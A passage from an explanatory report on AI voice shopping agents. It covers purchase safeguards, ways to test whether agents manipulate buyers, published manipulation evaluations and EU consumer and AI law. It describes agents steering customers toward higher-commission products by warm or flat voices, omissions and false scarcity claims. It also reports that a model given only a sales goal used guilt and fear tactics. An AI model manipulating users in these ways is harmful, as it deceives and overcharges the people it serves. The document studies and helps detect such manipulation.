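When a voice assistant asks a customer to reconsider a purchase, it should give a relevant fact, and its maker should not earn more if the customer changes their mind. If a customer asks for brand A, the assistant could meet both conditions by saying, "That's £3 more than brand B. Do you still want it?" It should ask only once, and only when something is unusual, such as a much higher price than last time or a second order in the same week. People would soon tire of a warning with every order and learn to say yes without listening.

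### Confirming the order

Before charging the card, the agent should read back the item, the total price and the seller. A read-back such as "One box of brand B from Harper's Household, £9 including delivery. Shall I order it?" takes about six seconds. It gives the cook another chance to hear the price, which listeners often missed in the chocolate experiment, and to notice if the agent misheard the product. Of the 30 people who used Food Genie, 24 wanted more information, such as an order summary and prices. But 13 complained about the mental effort of using sound alone, so the read-back should be short.

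Reading back the order helps only if the person answering is allowed to spend the money. Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* explains how to set a four-digit code, which the customer has to turn on in the app. Saying the code adds a few seconds to each order. The code is also weak protection, because a child nearby can overhear an adult saying it.

Voice recognition doesn't require users to say anything extra. According to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, an account holder can choose which members of the household can place orders, but the restriction doesn't cover digital purchases, such as Kindle books and Alexa "skills", which are apps that run on the assistant. A parent wrote in Tom's Guide that their children had bought an "extreme fart extension" for Alexa. That sounds like an add-on to a skill, in which case restricting orders to recognised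 voices would not have prevented the purchase. The parent could turn off voice purchasing altogether, but then the adults couldn't use it either.

Payment is easier to set up than these protections. When a customer first orders with a card, Amazon saves the details as the default for one-click purchases and also enables them for Alexa, according to Amazon's *Buy Now Ordering*. Someone who has only shopped on the website may therefore own a speaker that can charge their card. A safer set-up would ask whether the household wants to buy by voice, who may do so and how much they may spend.

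Spending limits are most reliable when the payment system enforces them. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes plans to let users set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can pay and decide when it needs approval. In OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the agent pays with a token that replaces the card details and has a maximum amount and an expiry date. Even if the agent misunderstands the user or is tricked, it can't spend more than the token allows.

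A spending limit reduces the damage from a bad purchase but may still allow one. A cap of £10 a box would rule out brand A, but a cap of £50 a month would allow four boxes of it. Those would cost the cook £12 more than four boxes of brand B. Codes and voice recognition don't stop the assistant from steering the cook either, because the cook knows the code and has the right voice.

The strictest form of confirmation takes place on a screen instead of by voice. With ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service for OpenAI's agents, the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase needs such a check and the agent has no access to the actual card details.

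This makes the price much harder to miss, but the cook has to dry their hands and find the phone. That seems excessive for a £9 box of tablets but reasonable for a £900 laptop. Customers could set an amount above which a spoken "yes" is not enough.

### Receipts, cancellations and refunds

A written receipt lets the buyer check what they heard. It could also list the alternative and its price, so that someone who bought brand A for £12 would see that brand B was £9. The receipt doesn't lengthen the conversation, but it arrives after the purchase, so it helps only if the buyer can still cancel.

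A short delay before dispatch allows time for that. If the tablets are due tomorrow, holding the order for two hours usually makes no difference to the cook. But Amazon also delivers thousands of groceries and other essentials within 30 minutes, and someone who needs eggs for dinner does not want to wait two hours. The shop could hold orders by default and skip the delay when the customer asks for fast delivery.

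Cancelling an Alexa order can be as easy as placing one. Amazon's *Place Orders with Alexa* tells customers to say "Cancel my order." On a phone, Amazon's *Cancel an Order* lists five steps, including choosing a reason, and the process works only before the order enters shipping. Amazon's *Cancel Items and Orders* adds that the seller must approve a cancellation once the order is in fulfilment. A voice assistant should tell the customer about these deadlines when it confirms the order.

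Returning a product by voice looks harder. The spoken commands Amazon lists for Alexa+ include "Where are my refunds?" but none for starting a return. Amazon's *Design the Product Recommendation* tells developers of Alexa skills to remind customers to visit their Amazon account on the retail site if they want to cancel. If the cook can buy the tablets in one sentence, they should be able to start a return in one, even if the details arrive by email.

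When someone books another company's service through Alexa+, that company sends a confirmation email, and the customer has to contact it about any problem, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*. Even if only that company can change the booking, the customer made it by talking to Alexa, so the assistant should at least pass on the complaint and tell the customer who is dealing with it.

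### Agents that buy unprompted

Some assistants can make purchases when nobody is talking to them. Amazon's Auto Buy feature buys a product once its price falls to a level the customer has set. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* explains that the customer ticks a box to give consent, and the software checks the price every 30 minutes. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* adds that people can set this up by speaking into the phone app. A request stays active for up to six months, and the order uses the customer's default card and address.

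A single Auto Buy request can lead to about 8,700 price checks, any of which could trigger a purchase. Modern Retail raises the concern that shoppers may receive garden tools they requested months earlier and no longer want. Amazon notifies the customer of the order and allows 24 hours to cancel, a period Techlicious also found in the company's Auto Buy FAQ in 2026.

Buying at once and allowing time to cancel is a good compromise, because asking for approval first could mean missing the sale price. But the chance to cancel protects only people who see the notification, so an announcement from a speaker in an empty kitchen would not be enough. Amazon could also send a short message after a month asking whether the customer still wants the product.

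The table compares Auto Buy with two other ways of shopping through an agent. Scheduled Actions let Alexa carry out recurring shopping tasks. Dots are OpenAI's personal agents, which look for useful tasks before the user asks.

| | Auto Buy | Scheduled Actions | Dots with ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The price reaches a target | A date or schedule | A request or the agent's own suggestion |
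| Who chooses the product | The customer | Alexa can | The agent can |
| When the customer approves payment | Once, in advance | At each checkout | At each purchase |

Auto Buy and Scheduled Actions each leave at least one important decision to the customer. With Auto Buy, the agent pays without asking again, but only for a product the customer has picked. Scheduled Actions can fill a cart with products that Alexa has picked, but the customer still has to check out.

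An agent that chose the product and paid for it would need much stronger safeguards. Suppose the cook says, "Keep us in dishwasher tablets," and uses a box a month. If the agent always bought brand A, the cook would pay £36 more a year than for brand B, and the maker would earn an extra £16.20. Nobody would hear an offer or a price. The cook should be able to set a maximum price and approve any change of brand, and commission should not affect how the agent ranks products.

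Steele reports that OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time. For now, agents make enough mistakes to justify asking the user first. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026), mentions a new test of everyday agents, based on more than ten million real interactions, in which the most advanced models failed more than a third of the time. The test covered everyday tasks in general, so the failure rate for simple orders may be much lower.

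An assistant that acts unprompted can also benefit the user. One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that notices a $300 price drop on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-protection policy and, if the user agrees, requests a refund. A loyal shopping assistant would do this even if the refund reduced its maker's commission.

### Who needs stronger protection?

Children have the strongest claim to special protection. Dubiel and colleagues cite an experiment at a primary school in which a conversational agent influenced children more than a human did. This was only one early study, but children need protection regardless, because they are usually spending someone else's money and may not realise that saying "yes" costs money. Assistants should therefore block all purchases by unrecognised speakers by default, including purchases of digital products. As a result,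 a guest, or a parent whose voice is altered by a cold, may have to use the phone.

The evidence on older adults is much less clear. AARP, an American organisation for older people, calls guardrails "essential" for shopping agents in *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, but this is advice, not evidence that older people are easier to influence. A 2014 review by the psychologists Michael Ross, Igor Grossmann and Emily Schryer found no compelling evidence that older adults fall victim to consumer fraud more often than younger people. Fraud differs from steering by a voice assistant, however, and no published experiment seems to have compared how older and younger people respond to the same spoken sales pitch.

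Voice agents can influence younger people too, as they did with students in the shipping experiment and young adults in the Mandarin one. Safeguards for older customers alone would not have covered either group.

Special treatment can also be insulting. Many people would rightly object if an assistant guessed from their voice that they were 75 and began asking whether they were sure. Even Food Genie's much younger users often found its advice patronising. In another study that Dubiel and colleagues describe, people liked the idea of an assistant that volunteered information, but none was happy with one that tried to limit their choices, for example by refusing to order unhealthy food.

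Age is a poor guide to who needs help. Someone with dementia may need a low spending limit or a relative who sees the receipts, while most people of the same age need neither. A 30-year-old who shops impulsively might also want a low limit. It would be better to offer these settings to everyone and let people choose them while they are able to.

The main difficulty for blind users is that many safeguards rely on a screen. A screen reader, software that reads a display aloud, gives them access to receipts and apps. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa+ Settings on Your Echo Devices with a Screen* lists one among its accessibility settings. But a screen reader also presents information one item at a time, so blind shoppers still can't see two prices, such as £12 and £9, together as sighted shoppers can. They may also take much longer to check the seller or cancel an order.

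Voice shopping particularly benefits people with visual impairments and older people, as Pias and colleagues point out, so restricting it would be a poor solution. Instead, the agent should be able to say everything the screen shows, including the seller, the full price and how to cancel. Approval by fingerprint should come with a spoken summary of the purchase. These features would also help a sighted cook with wet hands, and nobody would have to declare a disability to get them.

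### The tablet order, rewritten

In the original version, the cook asks for dishwasher tablets and the speaker says, "I found brand A for £12. Shall I order it?"

In a better version, the speaker replies, "Brand B costs £9 and is the better match, because it copes well with hard water. Brand A costs £12. We earn commission on both, but it doesn't change what I suggest. Which would you like?" The statement about commission is true because the software ignored commission when it ranked the brands. The voice sounds the same for both brands.

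The cook chooses brand B. The speaker reads back the order: "That's one box of brand B from Harper's Household for £9 including delivery, arriving tomorrow. Shall I order it?" When the cook says yes, it replies, "I've ordered it. The receipt is in your email. You can cancel before eight tonight by saying 'cancel my order.'"

If the cook chooses brand A instead, the speaker doesn't try to change the cook's mind. It has just given both prices, so it only reads back brand A at £12 and places the order once the cook agrees.

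At 150 words a minute, the speaker talks for about 29 seconds in the better version, compared with about four in the original. That is a lot to hear every month, but the cook needs to hear most of it only once. The next time the cook asks for tablets, the speaker can say, "Brand B again, £9, arriving tomorrow. Shall I order it?" This takes no longer than the original offer of brand A. If the price or the seller has changed, the speaker should say so before asking.

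## How can a designer test whether a voice agent manipulates?

In the rewritten tablet order, the speaker says that commission doesn't change what it suggests, and it reads out both brands in the same voice. The cook can't check either. The maker or an outsider with enough access could, but they would first have to turn the accounts of manipulation into something they can measure.

### Five measurements

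The accounts differ on what makes influence manipulative, so no single measurement can show whether a voice agent manipulates. Five measurements cover most of the criteria in these accounts.

| Question | What a "yes" suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do choices shift when only the voice changes? | The voice influences people | Whether it misleads them or helps them hear |
| Do recommendations shift when only the commission changes? | The agent steers | Whether anyone follows the recommendation |
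| Do users fail to notice? | The influence is hidden | Whether it changed what they chose |
| Do users change their minds once told? | They would have wanted to know | Whether they dislike the product or the secrecy |
| Do users end up with a worse or dearer product? | The influence harms them | Whether the agent gave them honest reasons |

Carroll and colleagues describe four marks of manipulation. A designer can test for incentives by swapping commissions, for covertness by asking users what they noticed, and for harm by checking the product. Evidence of the fourth, intent, is more likely to be in the company's emails and its instructions to the model than in customers' behavior.

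A change in customers' choices doesn't prove manipulation, because good reasons also change choices. Suppose a new voice raises brand B's share of sales from 70% to 80%. Perhaps the old voice mumbled "nine pounds" and more customers now hear the price, which nearly everyone would call an improvement. Unchanged sales don't rule out manipulation either. If the agent falsely says that only two boxes of brand A are left and nobody believes it, sales stay the same, but the agent has still given customers false information.

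A designer can test whether a new, warmer voice helps users or pressures them by having it describe each brand in turn. If each brand sells more when the warm voice describes it, the voice is pushing people toward whatever it describes rather than helping them find the better tablets. The designer can also give users a short quiz on the prices. If the warm voice sells more of brand A but fewer users can recall that it costs £12, it is hard to argue that the voice is clearer.

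### Testing one warm voice

A voice agent's maker could recruit people who need dishwasher tablets and give them money to spend. Everyone would hear both brands and both prices in the same order. The software would randomly assign each person to hear brand A described in a plain voice or a warm one, and nothing else would differ. The maker should use recordings, because a language model words its replies differently each time. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, for example, the phone agents all had the same instructions, but their conversations could still differ.

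The analysis has to include everyone the software assigned to a voice, even those who bought nothing. If the warm voice keeps more undecided people listening, comparing only buyers would mean comparing different kinds of people.

Say that 20% choose brand A in the plain voice, and the maker wants to be able to detect a rise to 25%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when the voice makes no difference, and want an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

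n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.25. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The calculation has three steps:

1. The first two numbers give (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84.
2. The variation in people's choices is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.3475.
3. The squared difference is 0.05² = 0.0025, so n = 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,090.

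The test therefore needs about 2,180 people. If the warm voice has the assumed effect, about 218 people in the plain group and 273 in the warm group will choose brand A. Smaller effects take many more people to detect. A rise from 20% to 22.5% would require about 4,200 people per group, and the effects of voice alone are often no larger than that.

With 36 people, 18 in each group, the same formula gives 80% power only if the warm voice raises brand A's share from 20% to about 62%, and the formula slightly overstates power for groups this small. If each person heard both voices and made two unrelated choices, a rise to about 50% would be enough. The Mandarin experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which had 36 people, could therefore detect a jump of 58.8 points, but an experiment of that size would almost always miss a jump of five points.

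A small experiment that detects a small effect will exaggerate its size. With 18 people per group, a difference has to be about 27 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference is five points, any significant result in the right direction will show a difference more than five times as large.

A single purchase also can't show whether people get used to a voice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an expressive voice, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. A shop could run a similar test with weekly grocery purchases.

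### Swapping the commissions

The maker can test whether commission affects the recommendations without involving any customers, by sending its agent the same 1,000 requests twice, once with the real commissions and once with both set to zero. Suppose the agent puts brand A first 620 times with the real commissions and 240 times without them. Under the definition of commercial influence that Qiu and Mei use, the commission's influence on the ranking is 62% − 24% = 38 percentage points.

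The maker should compare the descriptions as well as the order, since an agent could always name brand B first and then say that it leaves marks. Qiu and Mei list comparison with such a baseline as the way to detect slanted framing. They also point out that people can't easily detect or contest an omission. Comparing the two sets of answers makes an omission easy to spot, because brand B appears in only one of them.

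The test can still miss what the software learned from past commissions, because setting today's commission to zero won't undo that learning. An outsider usually can't run the test, because the company controls the commissions. Salvi and colleagues similarly say that audits in general are difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs.

### Asking the buyers

Asking people whether the agent tried to influence them may make them suspicious, so the designer should start with an open question, such as "Why did you choose this brand?" The designer can then ask whether the agent seemed to favour a product, and which one. The designer should ask the same questions of people who heard no steering, because some of them will also say yes. In the book experiment, people in the search group who reported bias identified the promoted titles only about as often as they would have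 by guessing, while most people in the persuasion group who reported bias identified them correctly. Asking which product the agent favoured therefore separates people who noticed the steering from people who distrust shops in general.

To find out whether buyers stand by their choice, the maker has to tell them what it did and offer a real alternative. It might say, "We used a warmer voice for brand A because it sells more. Would you like brand B instead, and £3 back?" Too large an offer can hide differences between the groups being compared. When Salvi and colleagues piloted their experiment with a $2 alternative to the book, almost everyone took the money. They chose $1 because about 35% of people then kept the book.

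Some people will switch because they resent the trick, and others because they hadn't realized that brand B was cheaper. The maker could distinguish these reasons by reminding half the buyers of the prices alone and telling the other half about the voice as well. Any extra switching in the second half would be due to learning about the voice.

For the last measurement, the maker needs to decide in advance which product is better for whom. Otherwise it can claim that whatever sold was what customers wanted. If the warm voice raises brand A's share from 20% to 25%, 50 of every 1,000 cooks each pay £3 extra for tablets that suit them slightly less well. That adds up to £150, or an average of 15p across all 1,000 cooks, which makes the effect on those 50 look trivial.

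### Auditing a live system

Experiments with recordings can't show what an agent says to real customers next month. For that, an auditor can use scripted callers, who make the same requests from ordinary accounts at different times of day. A script for the tablets might have the caller do the following:

1. Ask for dishwasher tablets without naming a brand.
2. Sound doubtful about the price.
3. Refuse the first offer.
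4. Ask whether the agent earns commission.
5. Place an order, then cancel it.

The callers can be synthetic too. *RealityTest* (2026), which examines whether AI models disclose that they are AI, used speech software to produce spoken questions with natural fillers and hesitations. It checked the recordings against the script by transcribing 75 of them in five languages, and recovered between 86% and 100% of the original text. An audit needs a check like this because an agent that offers the wrong product may simply have misheard the caller.

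The auditor should keep the audio with the transcript. A transcript of the cancellation dialogue that Owens and colleagues invented looks fair because it doesn't show the drop in volume.

Software can measure the pitch, pace, loudness and pauses in each recording. The auditor can then compare how the agent describes the same product when it is sponsored and when it isn't. Comparing two different brands is riskier, because a long brand name takes longer to say and a question ends on a different pitch from a statement. For pitch, semitones are more useful than hertz because they allow comparisons between high and low voices. In the Mandarin experiment, the exaggerated authoritative voice was about two semitones lower than the neutral one.

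The auditor should also choose a few features in advance, because comparing 20 features at the 5% level would produce about one "significant" difference on average even if the agent treated every product alike. A real difference in sound shows only that the agent treats the products differently. The auditor would need an experiment to find out whether this changes what people buy.

Complaints and returns are easy to monitor, since companies already record them, but they miss most steering. Few people complain about £3, and nobody complains about a cheaper brand they never heard of. Returns are also rare, so changes are hard to detect. By the same formula as before, detecting a rise from 4% to 6% would take about 1,860 purchases in each group. A sudden increase after a change of voice or script is worth investigating, but a low return rate doesn't show that the agent is honest.

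### Can software recognise manipulative speech?

A company can't have people listen to millions of recordings, so software that could pick out the manipulative ones would be useful. *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the first study to try this with spoken dialogue, found that it works badly. The researchers took film dialogues whose written versions had already been labelled for manipulation in earlier research, turned them into synthetic speech, and played 340 clips to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small AI model that accepts audio. The model identified 87 of the 250 manipulative clips (34.8%) and correctly classified 74 of the 90 others as not manipulative (82.2%).

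The model labeled nearly four-fifths of the manipulative clips it caught as either intimidation or persuasion and seduction. Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied on how the speech sounded, such as a stern or warm tone, and missed tactics that depend on meaning, such as making excuses. That would be a serious weakness in a shop, where a misleading comparison is more likely than a threat. Two other models the researchers tried kept flagging harmless clips, for instance because someone sounded agitated.

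People found the task hard as well. Eight volunteers judged 100 of the conversations, some as text and some as audio. Their majority verdict matched the original label for 72 conversations in text but only 56 in audio. Half of the 100 were labelled "manipulative", so random guessing would have matched about 50. The labels may be part of the problem, since they came from people who read the dialogues and never heard them. The synthetic voices' delivery may also have been too poor for anyone to recognise the manipulation.

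If 100 of a company's 10,000 recordings were manipulative, software with these error rates would catch about 35 of them and wrongly flag about 1,760 others. Only about 2% of the flagged recordings would be manipulative. Newer and larger models may well do better, but they would have to do much better to be useful when manipulation is rare.

Detectors designed for text have a different limitation, which is that their scores may not track how much a conversation changes a user's beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people typed everyday questions to a chatbot, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as encouraging spending. The researchers used prompts from four existing detection methods to give each conversation nine scores, then compared the scores with how far the person's belief had moved.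 Eight scores had no detectable relationship with belief change, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137.

Recognising a tactic and predicting its effect are different tasks, so Shen and colleagues don't conclude that the detectors are useless. AI models did better when the researchers asked them directly to predict each person's final belief, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but their predictions were still wrong by an average of 14 to 17 points on a 100-point scale.

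Qiu and Mei cite research in which software reliably identified adverts inserted into generated text, but they note that this reliability doesn't extend to subtler framing. For now, a company could reasonably use detectors to decide which recordings a person should listen to first, but not to certify an agent as safe.

### Published tests from 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed manipulation tests by a developer. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out how it checks advanced models for severe risks, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk areas. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the company's manipulation threshold as still exploratory. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead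 to severe harm, which is far more serious than paying an extra £3 for tablets.

The methods are useful for smaller harms too. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. One of three groups read cards that favoured one side. The other two typed to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting people to put more money into a risky fund. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one of these two groups, while with the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

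The researchers had an AI judge count the replies that contained any of eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. This measures harm in the process, which El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish from harm in the outcome. The researchers also recorded whether people changed their beliefs and then acted on them, for example by giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement. They call this "persuasive" rather than manipulative success, because good arguments could have produced it too.

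In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. But the two versions changed people's beliefs and actions about equally often, and both were generally more effective than the cards. Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate an agent's influence. The 8.8% is also troubling because it suggests that a company can get a model to appeal to guilt and fear just by giving it something to sell.

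Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. They may have put people off, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. If they do put people off, the speaker's line about the children's plates could reduce its maker's sales.

Success in one area didn't predict success in another. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version with only a goal strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a maker that sells speakers in several countries can't rely on a test from just one country.

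Unlike the cards, the model could converse and had a goal, so it is hard to say which difference caused the changes. A better comparison for a voice agent would be the same agent with no commission to earn.

Governments have tested persuasion more than manipulation. The UK government's AI Security Institute took part in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In its first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had a higher estimated effect than the AI systems' average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. Both that study and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared the opinions of people an AI had tried to persuade with those of a control group. Such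 comparisons measure how much the AI changed people's opinions, but not whether it used fair means.

Academic tests have mostly covered what models write. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 conversational scenarios covering 15 manipulation strategies, and used an AI judge for scoring. The risk of manipulation varied significantly with the scenario and the strategy.

All of these tests used text. In the main developer test with speech, OpenAI compared GPT-4o with people on political topics in 2024. DT Next's *Latest AI model poses medium risk for political persuasion via text* reported that the AI's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human ones, and its conversations 65% as much. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* concludes that the voice mode did not meaningfully increase the risks OpenAI had assessed. The test is more than two years old, and AI systems have since become more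 persuasive than expert humans in typed conversation, so its result is weak evidence about the voice agents of late 2026. King says that Google DeepMind will study audio next.

Because of this gap, an agent could pass every text test while reading a sentence about brand A warmly and one about brand B flatly, since the judge would see only two fairly worded sentences.

### Experimenting on customers

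Akbulut and colleagues say it would be indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented the funds and supplements. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video explaining the deception and took a quiz to show they had understood it. Shen and colleagues also had approval to deceive people about the chatbot's aims. Their participants agreed to take part, the topics excluded extreme harms, and everyone learned of the hidden aim at the end.

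Customers who hear a trial voice at home usually get none of this. The maker can reply that companies test scripts and voices all the time, and that a shop may switch everyone to a warmer voice without asking, so it would be strange to forbid an experiment that could reveal the harm. This is a good argument for measuring the effects of a voice the maker would introduce anyway, but not for trying out a voice because it might get people to overpay, since both the experiment and the launch would then be wrong.

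People who have agreed to be in a study may listen more carefully than they normally would while cooking, for example. But they don't need to know exactly what the study is about. The maker could ask customers whether they are willing to take part in occasional shopping experiments, promise that they won't lose money, and explain each experiment afterwards. The maker should exclude children and households where it can't tell who is speaking.

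The maker can also run a less harmful version of the experiment. It could give the warm voice to brand B, so that anyone the voice sways saves £3 and gets slightly better tablets. This would show how strongly the voice affects choices, though a warm voice might work less well for a worse product. If the maker already uses a warm voice for brand A, it could test removing it.

If the maker has to test the warm voice on brand A, it should refund the £3 difference. In the experiment with 1,090 people per group, the warm voice would lead about 55 people to buy brand A instead of brand B. Nobody can tell which 55, so the maker would have to refund all 273 people in the warm group who chose brand A, about £820 in total.

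## What does the law forbid and require?

No law in the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States or China forbids a company from choosing a voice because it increases sales. General rules on AI, advertising, orders and phone calls determine whether a voice assistant may read out brand A in a warm voice and brand B in a flat one. The AI rules are the newest, but the older consumer rules matter more for a £3 overcharge.

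### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. A regulator has to establish all four of its elements. The table applies them to the warm and flat voices.

| Element | The two voices |
|---|---|
| The system uses techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Arguably met, if the maker chose the contrast because cooks don't notice it |
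| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful, because the cook hears both prices |
| People make a decision they would not otherwise have made | Met for perhaps one cook in a hundred |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Almost certainly not met |

An effect is enough for the second element, so nobody has to prove that the maker wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025 and not binding on courts, accept that a system can pick up manipulative techniques during training without anyone intending it. Software that stops mentioning brand B because leaving it out earns more commission could therefore meet the first two elements.

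Most shopping cases would fail the fourth condition, significant harm. Under the guidelines, financial loss can count as harm, and its significance depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be undone. A £3 loss is small, and a cook who returns the tablets gets the money back. The ban also covers harm to groups. Across a million orders, a voice that persuaded one cook in a hundred to buy the tablets would cost 10,000 people £3 each, or £30,000 in total, but it is hard to call a group significantly harmed when each member has lost so little. Recital 29 of the Act adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with other laws, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

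Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a hidden or deceptive technique, but the harm must again be significant. For example, an agent might learn that a customer with dementia agrees to anything it offers twice, and sell them £40 of unneeded goods a week. A loss of £2,080 a year could well be significant. Merely being distracted while cooking is not one of the listed vulnerabilities.

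A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Neither ban covers ordinary overselling, which falls under other laws.

### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. The information must be clear and must come no later than the first interaction. The exception probably covers a smart speaker that someone has plugged in and addressed by name, but it does not cover a human-sounding agent that phones a restaurant.

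The duty to inform listeners has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. In its proposal for the Omnibus, the Commission also proposed delaying a related duty to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, but only for systems already on the market. The proposal did not change the duty to inform listeners.

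Under Article 50(3), a business that uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it. The Act defines this as a system that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include how a voice sounds. A speaker that detected doubt in the sound of the cook's "Twelve pounds?" would probably qualify, but one that used only the words would not. Article 5 bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. A shop may therefore adjust its sales pitch to a customer's tone of voice if it gives notice and meets its other duties, including the high-risk duties that the Omnibus postponed to December 2027. Rosenberg's proposed ban on adapting persuasion to tone of voice goes well beyond the Act.

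### Misleading by omission and by presentation

The maker's commission falls under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers misleading and aggressive conduct by any trader targeting consumers in the EU. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, calls it a "general safety net". A practice can breach the directive without causing significant harm. It is misleading if it deceives the average consumer, or is likely to, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, even if they overpay by only £3.

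The false claim that two boxes are left clearly breaks this rule. Hiding the commission when it determines the ranking very probably does too. Since May 2022, the directive's list of banned practices has included giving search results without clearly disclosing payment for a higher position. The law that added this item defines ranking regardless of the technology used, so a spoken order of products should count. According to that law, payment can be a higher commission that specifically leads to a higher ranking. When the maker's software gives commission a weight of 0.10, brand A comes first only because of its commission, and the speaker should tell the user this.

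The voices are harder to challenge. Under Article 6, the overall presentation can be misleading even when every fact is correct, which could in principle cover reading out one brand in a dismissive tone. But the test concerns the average consumer, whom EU law assumes to be reasonably well informed and observant. A voice that changes one decision in a hundred arguably doesn't change the average consumer's decision. In the *Compass Banca* case of November 2024, about loans sold together with insurance, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. It did not treat every use of a bias as unfair, so a regulator would still need evidence that the voice was likely to distort what people bought.

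The guilt-inducing remark about the children's plates would count as aggressive only if it amounted to harassment, coercion or undue influence and significantly impaired the cook's freedom of choice. A single remark is unlikely to meet that test, but repeating the offer after several refusals might. The directive also bans persistent unwanted solicitation by phone and other remote media.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the article applies only to platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers. A marketplace that hosts other sellers is a platform, but a shop selling its own stock is not, and most small firms are exempt. The exclusion also means that the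 article applies to few sales tactics. SVR Verbraucherfragen's *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a German policy brief, cites the uncertainty about which cases Article 25 covers as an example of unclear law that authorities can no longer enforce effectively.

### Orders placed by voice

Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* lists six EU laws that protect consumers in digital contracts. Of these, the Consumer Rights Directive matters most when a user agrees to buy something through a voice assistant. It requires the seller to give certain information before a distance sale. If the channel allows little time or space, as a speaker without a screen does, the seller can provide some of this information elsewhere. But the buyer must still hear the product's main characteristics, the seller's identity, the total price and the right to withdraw, plus the duration and cancellation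 terms of any ongoing contract.

The read-back suggested earlier, "One box of brand B from Harper's Household, £9 including delivery", covers most of this, but it leaves out the buyer's right to withdraw within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. An agent that mentions only a chance to cancel before eight tonight understates how long buyers have. If the seller never tells them about the right, EU law extends the period by up to 12 months.

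The buyer must also expressly acknowledge that the order means paying, or the contract doesn't bind them. So on a website, the final button has to say something like "order with obligation to pay". In a 2022 case about hotel bookings, the Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, not the surrounding page. By analogy, "Shall I add it?" is risky for a seller, and "Shall I order it for £9?" is much safer.

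Since 19 June 2026, sellers in the EU have also had to offer an online withdrawal function for contracts made through an online interface. The law's drafters had buttons in mind, and it doesn't clearly give someone who ordered by voice the right to withdraw the same way.

When software buys for its user, it is unclear whether anyone receives the information. The European Law Institute's *Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* proposes that these duties continue to apply when a consumer uses a digital assistant. This is a recommendation by legal scholars and practitioners and has no legal force.

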